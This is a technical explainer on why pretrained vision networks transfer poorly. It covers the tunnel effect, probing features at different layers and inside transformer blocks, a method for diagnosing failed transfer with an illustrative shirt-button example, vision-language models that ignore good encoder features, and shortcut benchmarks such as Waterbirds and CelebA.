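A linear classifier can separate many classes even when the features have low rank. A hundred classes spaced around a circle need only two directions, because a straight line can separate each one from the rest. Transfer is difficult because the remaining directions are the ones that separate the source classes, and the target classes may hardly differ along them.

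### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk and colleagues were the first to describe this as dividing the network into two parts. They trained networks of three designs, including VGG and ResNet, on collections of photographs 32 pixels square. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and CINIC-10 is larger, with 10 classes. They then fitted a linear probe to every layer to predict the source classes.

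In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, the probe on layer 7 of 19 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. The researchers call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. Accuracy on the source classes hardly changed in the tunnel, but the numerical rank of the representations fell to about ten, the number of classes. Representations of images in the same class moved closer to their class average, and the class averages moved further apart.

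The table shows where the probes reached 95% and 98% of the final accuracy. The first network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no sliding filters, so each unit takes in the previous layer's whole output.

| Network | Training data | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG, 19 layers | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
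| VGG, 19 layers | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The boundary is not always sharp. In the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it moves by nine layers when the threshold rises from 95% to 98%.

To test transfer, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted new probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy on these classes rose through the extractor and fell in the tunnel, closely following the numerical rank. In most experiments, the last layer before the tunnel was the best one for the new classes. The two datasets have different classes but contain the same kind of small photograph, so unfamiliar-looking images are an unlikely explanation for the decline.

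The researchers also trained networks on parts of CIFAR-100 and probed them with CIFAR-10. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to fall at an earlier layer. The mechanism predicts this, since a network with fewer classes to separate needs fewer directions. But the evidence linking rank to accuracy is still only a correlation, because the experiments did not change the rank while keeping everything else fixed.

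Extra depth mostly made the tunnel longer. In MLPs of different depths, the tunnel always began at about the fourth layer. It also formed very early in training, and in a VGG-19 the rank of the deeper layers collapsed within the first 75 steps. The tunnel's weights changed much less during training than the extractor's, but those changes mattered, because the network performed much worse when the researchers reset the tunnel's weights to their starting values.

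### How common the tunnel is

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, doubted that results from such small pictures would hold for other networks. They trained 64 networks, including vision transformers, VGGs and ResNets, and fitted 8,604 linear probes. Fifty-two of the networks learned from ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, with images from 32 to 224 pixels square. The other 12 learned from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The researchers tested each network on eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets.

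They also objected to locating the tunnel by accuracy on the source classes. In one 17-layer VGG trained on small pictures, source accuracy did not reach 95% of its final value until layer 14, but accuracy on the other datasets had been falling since layer 9. They therefore measured the loss on the new data directly:

*r* = 100 × *a*_last / *a*_best,

where *a*_last is the probe accuracy at the last representation and *a*_best is the highest accuracy at any layer. If a probe for bird species reaches 72% at layer 9 and 54% at the last representation, *r* is 100 × 54/72 = 75. The last representation thus retains 75% of the best performance. If it had reached 67%, *r* would be 93.

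A poor network can have a high *r*. If it scores 20% at both its best and last layers, its *r* is 100. The measure is also not adjusted for guessing. With ten equally common classes, a fall from 60% to 45% gives an *r* of 75, but guessing alone would score 10%, so the probe has kept 35 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 70%. Random errors in the probes can only push *r* below 100, because the best layer always scores at least as well as the last. This matters most for networks with many layers to choose from.

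Harun and colleagues averaged *r* over the eight datasets for each network and sorted the results into four groups.

| Tunnel | Performance retained (*r*) | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Below 80% | 39 |
| Medium | 80% to 90% | 13 |
| Weak | 90% to 95% | 8 |
| Negligible | 95% or more | 4 |

The tunnel effect was therefore common in these networks but not universal. The proportion with strong tunnels is weak evidence of how common they are in networks in general use, because the researchers deliberately included conditions that might produce them. For example, half of the experiments did not use data augmentation, the practice of showing a network randomly altered copies of its training images.

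Augmentation with random crops and flips raised the average performance retained from 64% to 78%. A randomly chosen augmented result is higher than a randomly chosen unaugmented one about two times in three. The next table gives this and four other comparisons.

| Change | *r* before | *r* after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Removing the first two pooling steps of a VGG, with 32-pixel images | 64.9% | 84.4% |
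| Increasing a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |
| Replacing a 17-layer VGG with 3-pixel first filters by a ResNet-18 with 7-pixel ones | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Replacing an 11-layer VGG with 75 weights per training image by a ResNet-34 with 168 | 87.2% | 62.8% |

The networks in the last two rows differ in several ways. The ResNet-34 has more weights per image than the VGG, but it is also much deeper. To separate such influences, Harun and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted *r* from eight properties of the network and its training. The number of source classes had the greatest effect, followed by augmentation. The number of weights per image, which Masarczyk and colleagues had considered the main cause, had only a minor effect. The choice between a convolutional network and a transformer mattered least. The model accounted for 62% of the variation in *r*.

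The researchers also tested the number of classes separately from the number of images. They trained an 11-layer VGG on 10,000 images in every run, divided into 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly reduced the tunnel. When they kept 100 classes and increased the images per class from 100 to 700, the tunnel changed relatively little. Someone choosing between two pretrained networks should therefore pay more attention to how finely the source labels divide the images than to the number of images. This is consistent with Kornblith and colleagues' explanation of their results on cars, which ImageNet sorts into only ten classes.

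Larger images also helped, though the size of the benefit depends on the measure. *r* did not change detectably between 32 and 64 pixels, and it improved only slightly between 32 and 224 pixels. But *r* compares layers within one network, so it does not reflect an improvement that all the layers share. A second measure multiplies the accuracy above chance on the source data by the accuracy above chance on the new data. On that measure, 224-pixel images scored much higher than 32-pixel ones.

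The most relevant test for people who reuse standard networks used eight existing ones, all pretrained on the full ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s each had a weak one. This is reassuring for target data similar to the eight test datasets, which mostly show ordinary objects and animals, but results could differ for satellite images or microscope slides.

The two studies also differ on what the tunnel does when a network moves from one task to another. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Swapping the tunnels from before and after the second training changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points, which suggested that the tunnel was not specific to either task. They then trained a new classifier for the first five classes, using the extractor from after the second training. The classifier reached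 74.4% accuracy when attached directly to the extractor, but only 56.1% with the first task's tunnel in between.

Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 classes from ImageNet-100. With 224-pixel images, swapping the later layers reduced accuracy on the first task from 74.4% to 54.3%. Fine-tuning recovered 57.2% with the later layers and 52.5% without them, so those layers were useful here. Removing the last layers is evidently not a safe general remedy, even in networks where source accuracy levels off early.

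Harun and colleagues therefore revised the hypothesis. In their version, the extractor grows longer as the training data become more diverse, and with enough diversity it takes up the whole network. They write that its length is proportional to diversity, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that the two tend to increase together.

### The dispute about vision transformers

Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that the middle layers of language models often gave better features than the last layer. Among the image networks they tested, only AIM showed the same pattern. AIM is autoregressive, meaning it learns to predict each part of a picture from the parts before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers concluded that autoregressive training was the cause.

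However, Bolya and colleagues (2025) found the best features in the middle layers of networks trained contrastively, meaning they learn to give matching inputs similar representations. Uselis and Oh (2025) found a similar pattern in ordinary vision transformers, especially under distribution shift.

*Layer by layer, module by module* offers an explanation for the disagreement. Skean and colleagues had tested their image networks only on ImageNet, which was part of those networks' training data, so the tests would not reveal a weakness that appears only on unfamiliar images. The paper therefore probes every layer of a transformer on 11 other datasets. The transformer has 86 million weights and was pretrained with ordinary labels on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. The paper then fine-tunes the network on each dataset and probes it again.

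Before fine-tuning, the last layers did well on flowers and on clean CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast or added noise, accuracy peaked in a middle layer and then fell. After fine-tuning, the last layer was the best on all of these datasets. This network was not autoregressive, so autoregressive training cannot be necessary for accuracy to fall in the later layers. The paper concludes that distribution shift is the main cause of the drop.

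That conclusion is reasonable if distribution shift includes a change of classes, but the experiment does not separate the effect of unfamiliar images from that of unfamiliar labels. Fine-tuning adapts the network to the new images and also trains its last layers to distinguish the new classes, and either could have straightened the curve. The tunnel experiments suggest that a change of classes alone can make the last layers worse for a new task.

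The ordering of the datasets is also uncertain. Nobody had measured how far each one was from the pretraining data, so the paper treated lower accuracy after fine-tuning as a sign of a greater shift. When Odonnat and colleagues repeated the experiment, this accuracy was 99.2% on flowers, 99.0% on CIFAR-10, 97.2% with altered contrast and 89.6% with speckle noise. But noise also destroys information, so some of the noisy pictures may be harder for any network to recognise.

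### Eight places inside each layer

Probing studies usually take the activations at the end of a transformer layer. Odonnat and colleagues compared that point with seven others inside the layer, using 15 networks and 18 datasets, which gave 270 pairs of network and dataset. The networks have between 22 million and 7 billion weights and belong to four families: ViT, trained with labels; DINOv2 and DINOv3, both trained without labels; and AIMv2, which is autoregressive.

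The table lists the eight places in the order a layer computes them. Normalisation rescales each token. The feed-forward part processes each token separately and first expands it into a longer list of numbers, from 1,024 to 4,096 in the ViT with 307 million weights. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the most accurate probe across all places and depths used that place.

| Place in the layer | What the step does | Best place in |
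|---|---|---|
| First normalisation | Rescales the tokens | 6.3% |
| Attention | Mixes information between patches | 7.4% |
| First addition | Adds the result to the tokens | 3.7% |
| Second normalisation | Rescales the tokens again | 9.3% |
| First feed-forward step | Expands each token with weighted sums | 0.4% |
| Feed-forward activation | Suppresses most negative values | 64.8% |
| Second feed-forward step | Reduces each token to its old length | 2.2% |
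| Second addition | Produces the layer's output | 5.9% |

The usual place, the layer's output, was best in only about one pair in 17. The feed-forward activation was best in almost two thirds.

To measure how much a better choice could help, the researchers defined the gain at layer *l* and place *m* as

*g*(*l*, *m*) = accuracy(*l*, *m*) − accuracy(last layer, output).

The largest gain across all layers and places is the most that choosing between them can add. For example, the 307-million-weight DINOv2 identified 70.3% of aircraft models from its last output. The best combination of layer and place added 6.5 percentage points, and the feed-forward activation in the last layer added 3.2, about half of the possible gain.

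On average across all pairs, it recovered 41.9%. Choosing the best layer but still probing its output recovered only 31.9%, while choosing the best layer for the activation recovered 78.1%. When the probe could be placed at different points inside a layer, the last layer was still most often the best. So when a probe on the last output does badly, the last layer may have computed suitable features that are harder to read after the feed-forward part has compressed them. Probing inside the last layer could help as much as going back to an earlier one.

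The activation is longer than the output, so it might do better simply because the probe has more numbers to work with. Odonnat and colleagues tested this with the first feed-forward step, which has the same length as the activation. In the 307-million-weight ViT, it averaged 64.3%, against 66.0% for the usual place and 68.2% for the activation, so extra length alone is not enough. But the first step only computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so it gives a linear probe no new directions to use. The activation function changes each value in a non-linear way before the program averages over the patches, which can create new directions. The activation may therefore still do better partly because it gives the probe more directions to use.

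Probing the last activation beat probing the usual place in only 63.7% of the pairs. The clearest exception was the 86-million-weight ViT, whose average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 55.2%, although the best choice of layer and place reached 65.2%. *Layer by layer, module by module* studied a network of the same size and kind and found that the activation worked well in middle layers and badly in the last ones. The next table shows some of that paper's results, with the best layer chosen separately for each place.

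| Dataset | Layer output | Feed-forward activation |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, speckle noise | 59.8% | 63.4% |
| Sketches | 33.0% | 34.9% |

In this network, the activation helped only on the harder datasets and lowered scores by several points on the easy ones. The larger study suggests that this pattern is not typical of larger networks, where the activation often did slightly better on easy datasets too.

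All these gains are upper limits because the layers were chosen using the test images, and Odonnat and colleagues also chose the last activation after seeing the results. The 41.9% figure is less likely to be inflated by chance than the others, since it uses the same choice for all 270 pairs, but a similar result on new networks and datasets would be more convincing.

### Harder transfer and damaged images

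Odonnat and colleagues measured how hard it is to transfer to a dataset by the average error of probes on the usual place, over all 15 networks. The possible gain tended to be larger for harder datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean that ranking the datasets by gain and by difficulty gives the same order). In the 307-million-weight networks, using the last activation improved accuracy in 25 of 28 tests on the datasets with the clearest distribution shifts, by 1.8 points on average.

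Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a network that already scores 99.6% cannot gain more than 0.4 points. Measuring the share of errors removed gives a different result. For the 307-million-weight ViT, the best choice raised accuracy on flowers from 89.9% to 95.3%, removing just over half of the errors. On infographics, one of the hardest datasets, it raised accuracy from 23.9% to 31.1%, which is a larger gain in points but removed only 9% of the errors. The correlation shows that more accuracy is available on hard datasets, but it doesn't show that the last output loses a larger proportion of the information that could be read from the network on those datasets.

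A more controlled test used CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test images with artificial damage added in steps of increasing severity, so the pictures and classes stay the same. The researchers trained each probe on 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and tested it on images with five types of damage (altered contrast, two kinds of noise, motion blur and snow) at severities 1, 3 and 5. As the damage grew more severe, the possible gain increased and the best depth moved towards earlier layers.

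The change in depth is better evidence than the change in gain, because lower accuracy leaves more room for improvement at any layer but would not by itself make earlier layers the best ones. The test also resembles a common failure, in which a classifier is trained on good photographs and then used on poor ones. It does not show whether the last layers can separate damaged images when the probe is trained on damaged images too. That was tested with three of the 18 main datasets, where the probes had 8,000 damaged training images.

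The last table compares the network with 307 million weights from each of the four families. A token here is one patch of one training image, or one of the few extra tokens that some networks add. The gains are in percentage points, averaged over the 18 datasets.

| Family | Tokens seen in pretraining | Accuracy at the last output | Gain at the last activation | Gain at the best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
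| ViT | 0.25 trillion | 66.0% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| DINOv2 | 1.75 trillion | 78.0% | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AIMv2 | 3.15 trillion | 79.4% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| DINOv3 | 3.90 trillion | 79.8% | 0.4 | 1.7 |

The gain was largest for ViT, which was trained on labels, and did not stand out for AIMv2, the autoregressive family. This is hard to reconcile with Skean and colleagues' explanation. The same study found that middle layers were clearly best in language models, with the best depth between 50% and 70% in all nine models it tested. In the image networks, middle layers were clearly best only on some datasets, such as the line drawings of Quickdraw.

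The gain also shrank as the amount of pretraining increased. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that a network trained on more images is more likely to have seen something like the target data. However, the order of the families depends on whether one counts images or tokens. AIMv2 saw about 12.3 billion images and DINOv3 about 4.1 billion, but DINOv3 saw more tokens because its training used ten crops of each image. If one counts images, the family with the most pretraining does not have the smallest gain. The researchers call these findings observational because the families also differ in design, training objective and data quality. Finding the cause would require training otherwise identical networks on different amounts of data and probing them on the same target images.

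## Telling one cause of failed transfer from another

When a reused network does badly, people usually suspect its features. One practitioner conjectures that the fault lies at one of three levels. The high-level features may be missing, so that the network detects buttons but not whether a button is fastened. The middle-level features may not suit a task such as finding neighbouring pieces of a jigsaw, which depends on exact detail along the edges. Or the low-level features may not work on a new style of picture, as when a network trained on photographs of dogs has to classify cartoon dogs. These guesses are based on practice rather than measurements, but published results bear on all three.

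### Evidence for the three suspects

A network may lack a high-level feature if the source labels did not require it. Kornblith and colleagues gave this explanation for why pretraining helped little with recognising car models. But a feature that is missing at the end of a network may be present earlier, like the distance information that *From Edges to Depth* found in the middle of a transformer. Calling a feature "missing" is therefore too broad a diagnosis, because the remedy depends on whether the network never learned the feature or lost it in later layers.

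A result in *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) counts against the jigsaw example's assumption that networks trained to classify whole pictures lose the fine detail needed for matching. Fu and colleagues marked a point in one picture and four candidate points in another picture of the same scene, taken in different lighting or from a different viewpoint. With no further training, they chose the candidate whose patch representation was most similar to the marked point's. A vision transformer trained only to classify ImageNet pictures found the right point 71.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Jigsaw pieces are harder to match, because neighbouring pieces show different parts of the picture and never the same point. Still, the patch representations keep a good deal of local detail, so if a jigsaw classifier fails, it is worth checking whether it averages over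 the patches, which would discard that detail.

Results on DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes in several styles, also cast doubt on the cartoon example. When Odonnat and colleagues probed the last output of the 307-million-weight DINOv2, accuracy was 82.3% on clip art and 77.9% on paintings, although the clip-art probe had only about two thirds as many training images. The ViT of the same size, trained on labelled images, scored 59.9% and 61.0%. Both networks classified satellite pictures, which look even less like ordinary photographs, with over 96% accuracy. Evidently, an unfamiliar style does not always ruin the features. But these probes were trained on pictures in the new style, and a classifier trained on photographs might still fail on clip art. DINOv2's 142 million pretraining images may also have included drawings.

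### Five causes and six measurements

The conjecture sorts faults by how abstract the features are. It is more useful to ask where the network loses the information that the task needs, because probes can locate that point. There are five possibilities:

- No layer ever learned to make the property readable.
- An earlier layer made it readable, and later layers discarded it because the source classes did not depend on it.
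- The last representation contains it, but the classifier gives most weight to something else, such as the background.
- The target images differ from the source images in colour, sharpness or style, and this upsets features that work well on source images.
- The image network represents the property well, but a later component, such as a language model, does not use it.

Six measurements help to separate the causes of failed transfer. The simplest is the existing classifier's accuracy on target images, compared with its accuracy on images like those it was trained on. This classifier can be the network's own if the target classes are also source classes. Otherwise, it is whichever classifier failed.

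The next two measurements are probes fitted with target labels, one on the last representation and one on each earlier layer. The fourth uses the same probes on an untrained copy of the network, as a control. The fifth, fine-tuning the whole network on the target data, estimates the achievable accuracy. The last repeats the probes and the fine-tuning with a quarter, half and all of the training labels to show whether accuracy is still rising as labels are added.

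The table gives the pattern to expect from each cause acting alone.

| Cause | Existing classifier | New probe on last representation | Best earlier probe | Untrained network | Fine-tuned network | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Poor | Poor | Poor | About as good as the trained one | Good, given enough labels | Probes level off at a low score |
| Learned but discarded later | Poor | Poor | Much better than the last | Worse than the best earlier layer | Good | Last probe levels off below the earlier one |
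| Present but weighted wrongly | Poor on target images | Good | No better than the last | Much worse | Little better than the new probe | New probe does well with few labels |
| Upset by changed image statistics | Good on source-like images, poor on target images | Recovers partly | Recovers partly | Worse than the trained one | Good | Probes level off below their score on source-like images |
| Present but unused by a later component | Whole system poor | Good | Often good | Much worse | Good, mainly if the later component trains | Probe does well with few labels |

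Fine-tuning is expected to succeed in every row of the table, so success does little to identify the cause. Failure is more informative. If fine-tuning also does badly, the labels may be wrong or too few, the training settings may be poor, or the pictures may not show the property, as when a tie hides a shirt button. A few people can easily check whether the property is visible by labeling the test pictures without seeing the existing labels.

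### The button example in numbers

Suppose a shop wants to know whether the shirts in its customers' phone pictures are fastened. It has already used catalogue photographs to fit a linear classifier on top of a frozen network. It labels 1,600 phone pictures, half of them showing fastened shirts, and sets aside 400 for testing. Each column of the next table uses invented accuracies to show what the shop might find if the named cause were responsible.

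| Measurement | Never learned | Discarded later | Weighted wrongly | Changed image statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier, catalogue photographs | 59% | 63% | 95% | 93% |
| Existing classifier, phone pictures | 54% | 56% | 60% | 58% |
| New probe on last representation, phone pictures | 58% | 62% | 90% | 71% |
| Best earlier probe, phone pictures | 59% | 86% | 89% | 75% |
| Best probe on an untrained copy, phone pictures | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
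| Fine-tuned network, phone pictures | 88% | 91% | 92% | 91% |

The existing classifier scores between 54% and 60% on the phone pictures in every column, so the shop could learn almost nothing from that score alone. With 400 test pictures, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The shop therefore cannot distinguish the trained network's 59% from the untrained network's 57%, but the gap between 62% and 86% is far too large to be due to chance.

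In the "weighted wrongly" column, the features were already good. Perhaps the catalogue showed fastened shirts on mannequins and unfastened ones laid flat, and the classifier relied on the mannequin, a shortcut that doesn't work on phone pictures. In the last column, a new probe recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Dim light and blur may have weakened the features themselves, so reweighting them is not enough.

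Before concluding that the network never learned the feature, the shop should check two more things. The first is whether averaging the patches may have hidden the feature, since a button fills very few of them. An attentive probe might reach 85% where the linear probe reached 58%. The second is whether the probe had enough labels. If the linear probe scores 57%, 58% and 58% with 300, 600 and 1,200 training pictures, more labels are unlikely to help it much. If it scores 58%, 65% and 72%, the feature is probably there and the shop needs more labels to find it.

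### Line drawings and cell images

Odonnat and colleagues' results on Quickdraw and RxRx1 show how much the best earlier probe can add to a diagnosis. Quickdraw, part of DomainNet, consists of simple line drawings. RxRx1 consists of microscope images of cells, labeled by the genetic treatment the cells received. In the 307-million-weight DINOv2, the researchers compared the last output with the best of the 192 places they probed. The table also includes the other DomainNet styles they tested. Its last column, calculated from their accuracies, gives the share of the last output's errors that were eliminated by probing the best place instead.

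| Images | Classes | Training images per class | Last output | Best place | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 345 | 113 | 82.3% | 83.1% | 5% |
| Paintings | 345 | 176 | 77.9% | 79.7% | 8% |
| Sketches | 345 | 163 | 73.9% | 76.7% | 11% |
| Infographics | 345 | 123 | 44.3% | 48.9% | 8% |
| Quickdraw | 345 | 400 | 59.6% | 68.0% | 21% |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 | 36 | 4.8% | 10.2% | 6% |

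Quickdraw and RxRx1 each have more than 34,000 test images, so using those images to choose the best place should have inflated its score by well under one point. Both gains are therefore real.

Quickdraw mostly fits the pattern of features that a network learns and then discards, or at least makes harder to read. Moving the probe to the feed-forward activation in the last layer recovered about 3.5 of the 8.4 points, and the rest required an earlier layer. Middle layers beat the last one on Quickdraw in all four families of network. The classes cannot be the whole explanation, because clip art has the same classes and gained only 0.8 points. The loss in the late layers probably also depends on the changed image statistics of sparse line drawings, so the two causes can evidently occur together.

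On RxRx1, probing at the best place more than doubled the accuracy, so the last output had lost something useful here as well. But the accuracy was still very low, at 10.2%, and the best place in a much larger network, the DINOv3 with 7 billion weights, reached only 12.1%. If late layers had discarded good features, a probe at an earlier layer should have done well. None did, so the most likely explanation is that the networks never learned most of the features that distinguish the treatments, or that they represent them in a form that a linear probe on averaged patches cannot use.

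The probe's score of 10.2% is more than 100 times better than chance, since guessing among 1,139 classes would be right about 0.09% of the time. The study tested only pretrained networks, 15 in all, so it doesn't show how much of that score an untrained network would also achieve.

There are several other possible explanations. One is that the probe had too few training images, about 36 per class. A small training set doesn't always prevent high accuracy, since the same network reached 81.6% on textures with 40 images per class and 99.6% on flowers with 10. But a probe needs more labeled images to find useful combinations of features when the features separate the classes poorly, and this one had to fit more than a million weights.

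The training and test images may also differ. RxRx1 belongs to WILDS, a collection chosen for naturally occurring distribution shifts, and cells photographed in separate laboratory runs can look different for reasons unrelated to their treatment. A probe that learned the peculiarities of some runs would do badly on others. The problem could also lie in how the cell images were prepared, because they went through the same resizing and colour adjustment as ordinary photographs. Some treatments may have no visible effect, so no method could tell them apart.

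Testing the probe on unused images from the same runs as its training images would show how much the difference between runs matters. If accuracy rose to 40%, for example, the features would be much better than they appear from the 10.2% result. An attentive probe would test the effect of averaging. Fine-tuning would test whether the images contain enough information, but Odonnat and colleagues fine-tuned on only four datasets, and RxRx1 was not one of them. Without these measurements, we can only say that the information is missing or not linearly readable.

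### When a later component ignores good features

So far the classifier has been a weighted sum, which is easy to replace. In a vision-language model, a much larger language model answers questions in words. An image encoder first turns the picture into patch representations, and a small network called a projector converts them into a form the language model accepts. A wrong answer may come from the encoder, the projector or the language model.

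Fu and colleagues compared such models with direct readouts of the models' image encoders. They tested four encoders, each connected to the same language model, Vicuña. Training had changed only the projector, so both sides of the comparison used identical image representations. For most tasks, the direct readout only measured the similarity between representations. For judging distance, the researchers first trained a small network to predict depth from the encoder's output. They also gave the vision-language models a blank image with the same question, to see how well the models could guess from the text alone.

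The table shows the results with DINOv2 as the encoder.

| Task | Guessing | Direct readout | Vision-language model | Same model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two pictures of one scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a part on two objects of one kind | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts that have the same use | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Choose the nearer of two objects | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
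| Choose the picture in the same art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the different object among 3 or 4 pictures | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

Reading the encoders directly gave better results than the full vision-language models on every task, with all four encoders. The largest average drop across encoders was 45.5 percentage points, for matching points in one scene. DINOv2 was the best encoder on five of the six tasks when read directly, but it never produced the best vision-language model. Someone who chooses an encoder by the whole system's answers could therefore discard the one with the best features.

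The comparison somewhat favors the readouts. In the matching tasks, the readout uses the exact positions of the marked points, while the vision-language model has to find the dots in the picture and read the letters beside them. The depth readout was also trained for its task. These differences, rather than a failure to use the features, may explain some of the gap.

Fu and colleagues did three further tests to locate the problem. First, they repeated the readouts after the projector and in the layers of the language model. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same, with the main exceptions in the last layer, where it fell sharply for DINOv2 on art style and on parts with the same use. Next, they used 1,000 examples per task to train up to ten extra inputs to act as a better prompt, but this helped only slightly. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000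 examples per task, with 16.7 million trainable weights in each case. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. In the matching tasks, it also increased attention to the marked points, which fits the suspicion that finding those points was part of the difficulty.

The same training made the models less inclined to favour particular letters. Total variation distance measures this bias as half the sum of the absolute differences between how often a model gives each answer and how often that answer is correct. If four answers are each correct 25% of the time and a model chooses A 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the distance is (0.45 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.45. For matching points in one scene, the distance was 0.494 at first, 0.364 after training the projector and 0.121 after training the language model. A small distance does not mean that the answers are right, because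 a model that guessed evenly would also have a small distance.

A later component can learn to compensate for an earlier one, so the fault may have begun earlier even if training the language model helps most. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, disrupted attention in three models built on CLIP and found that the language model could largely make up for less developed image representations. The stronger evidence in Fu and colleagues' study is that readouts inside the language model were good but its answers were poor. Language models do not always compensate, however. When the encoder of InternVL, another vision-language model, did badly on a task, the whole model did too.

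*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) probed the image information stored at each layer of the language model. The probes showed that the model refined the information it received, but some of the visual information in those layers made its perception worse. A good probe result inside a language model therefore doesn't guarantee that the information helps with the answer.

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision-language models still often fail at tasks requiring fine visual detail even when their representations contain the necessary information. It attributes these failures to training that focuses on translating images into text, which leaves the models able to reason only about things they have words for. This would explain why matching points is so hard, since an arbitrary point on a wall has no name.

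*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that the deeper layers often attended to the right region of the picture even when the answer was wrong. Attention to a region does not prove that a model extracted the right information from it. The paper's more convincing evidence is that masks emphasising the regions that the deeper layers attended to improved accuracy, without any training, in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for commercial models whose internal activations are not public, so it is uncertain whether the strongest current systems have this fault.

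Probes at several points in a failing vision-language model can help locate the fault. *Response Wide Shut?* puts them on the encoder, after the projector and on the language model's output, and compares their accuracy with that of the model's answers. If accuracy is high at the encoder but low after the projector, the projector is the likely cause. If it is high at all three points but low in the answers, the language model is probably not using the information it has.

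### Patterns that fit more than one cause

Low probe accuracy at every layer is the hardest pattern to interpret because it has several possible causes. The network may never have learned the feature, or the change in the images may have disrupted it. The feature may also be present but hidden by averaging across the image, readable only by a non-linear probe, or missed because the probe had too few labels. An attentive probe can help check whether averaging is the cause, and a plot of accuracy against the number of labels can help show whether the probe needs more labels.

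One can test for changed image statistics by altering source-like images with known labels to resemble the target images, for example by blurring or darkening them. If probes did well on the originals but their accuracy on the altered copies falls from the first layers onwards, the change in the images is a sufficient explanation for the failed transfer. If accuracy stays high on the altered copies, that particular change is probably not the cause.

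Another check, which needs no labels, compares each early unit's average activation on target images with its average and standard deviation on source images. If a unit averages 1.0 on source images with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 3.0 on target images, its average has moved by four standard deviations. Later layers then receive inputs that were rare in pretraining. A large shift shows which layers to examine first, but it does not establish that accuracy suffers, since the later layers may still work well on these inputs.

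When a probe on an earlier layer outperforms one on the last layer, the later layers may have discarded the feature or only made it harder to read. Probing inside the last layer, or fitting a small non-linear probe there with a control for memorisation, can distinguish these cases. If either probe does as well as the one on the earlier layer, the information is still present in the last layer. This matters when choosing a repair, because retraining the final layers cannot recover information missing from their input.

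If a new probe on the last representation performs well but the existing classifier performs poorly, this suggests that the classifier's weights are wrong. But changed image statistics can produce the same result if they shift all the representations in a consistent way, because a new linear classifier can correct for that. To distinguish these causes, the shop in the example could refit its classifier on catalogue photographs in which fastened and unfastened shirts appear equally often on mannequins. If this classifier works on phone pictures, the mannequins were the problem. If it still fails, although a probe trained on phone pictures succeeds, the phone pictures differ from the catalogue photographs in a way that affects the classifier. In both cases a classifier fitted to phone pictures would work for now, but in the second case it might fail again when customers buy phones with different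 cameras.

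## Finding and correcting reliance on misleading features

The shop's classifier in the last example may have recognised fastened shirts by the mannequins wearing them. The mannequins would then be a shortcut, the term researchers use for a feature that predicts the label in the training images but not in general. Shortcuts are easy to overlook because they also raise accuracy on test images from the same source as the training images. Finding one usually requires test images in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

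### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) set up two image tests that later research on shortcuts has used heavily. For Waterbirds, they placed photographed birds on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, and the network has to tell the two kinds apart. The other test uses CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity faces. The network has to decide whether the person is blond, and the shortcut is the person's sex.

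*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the number of images in each group.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
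| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

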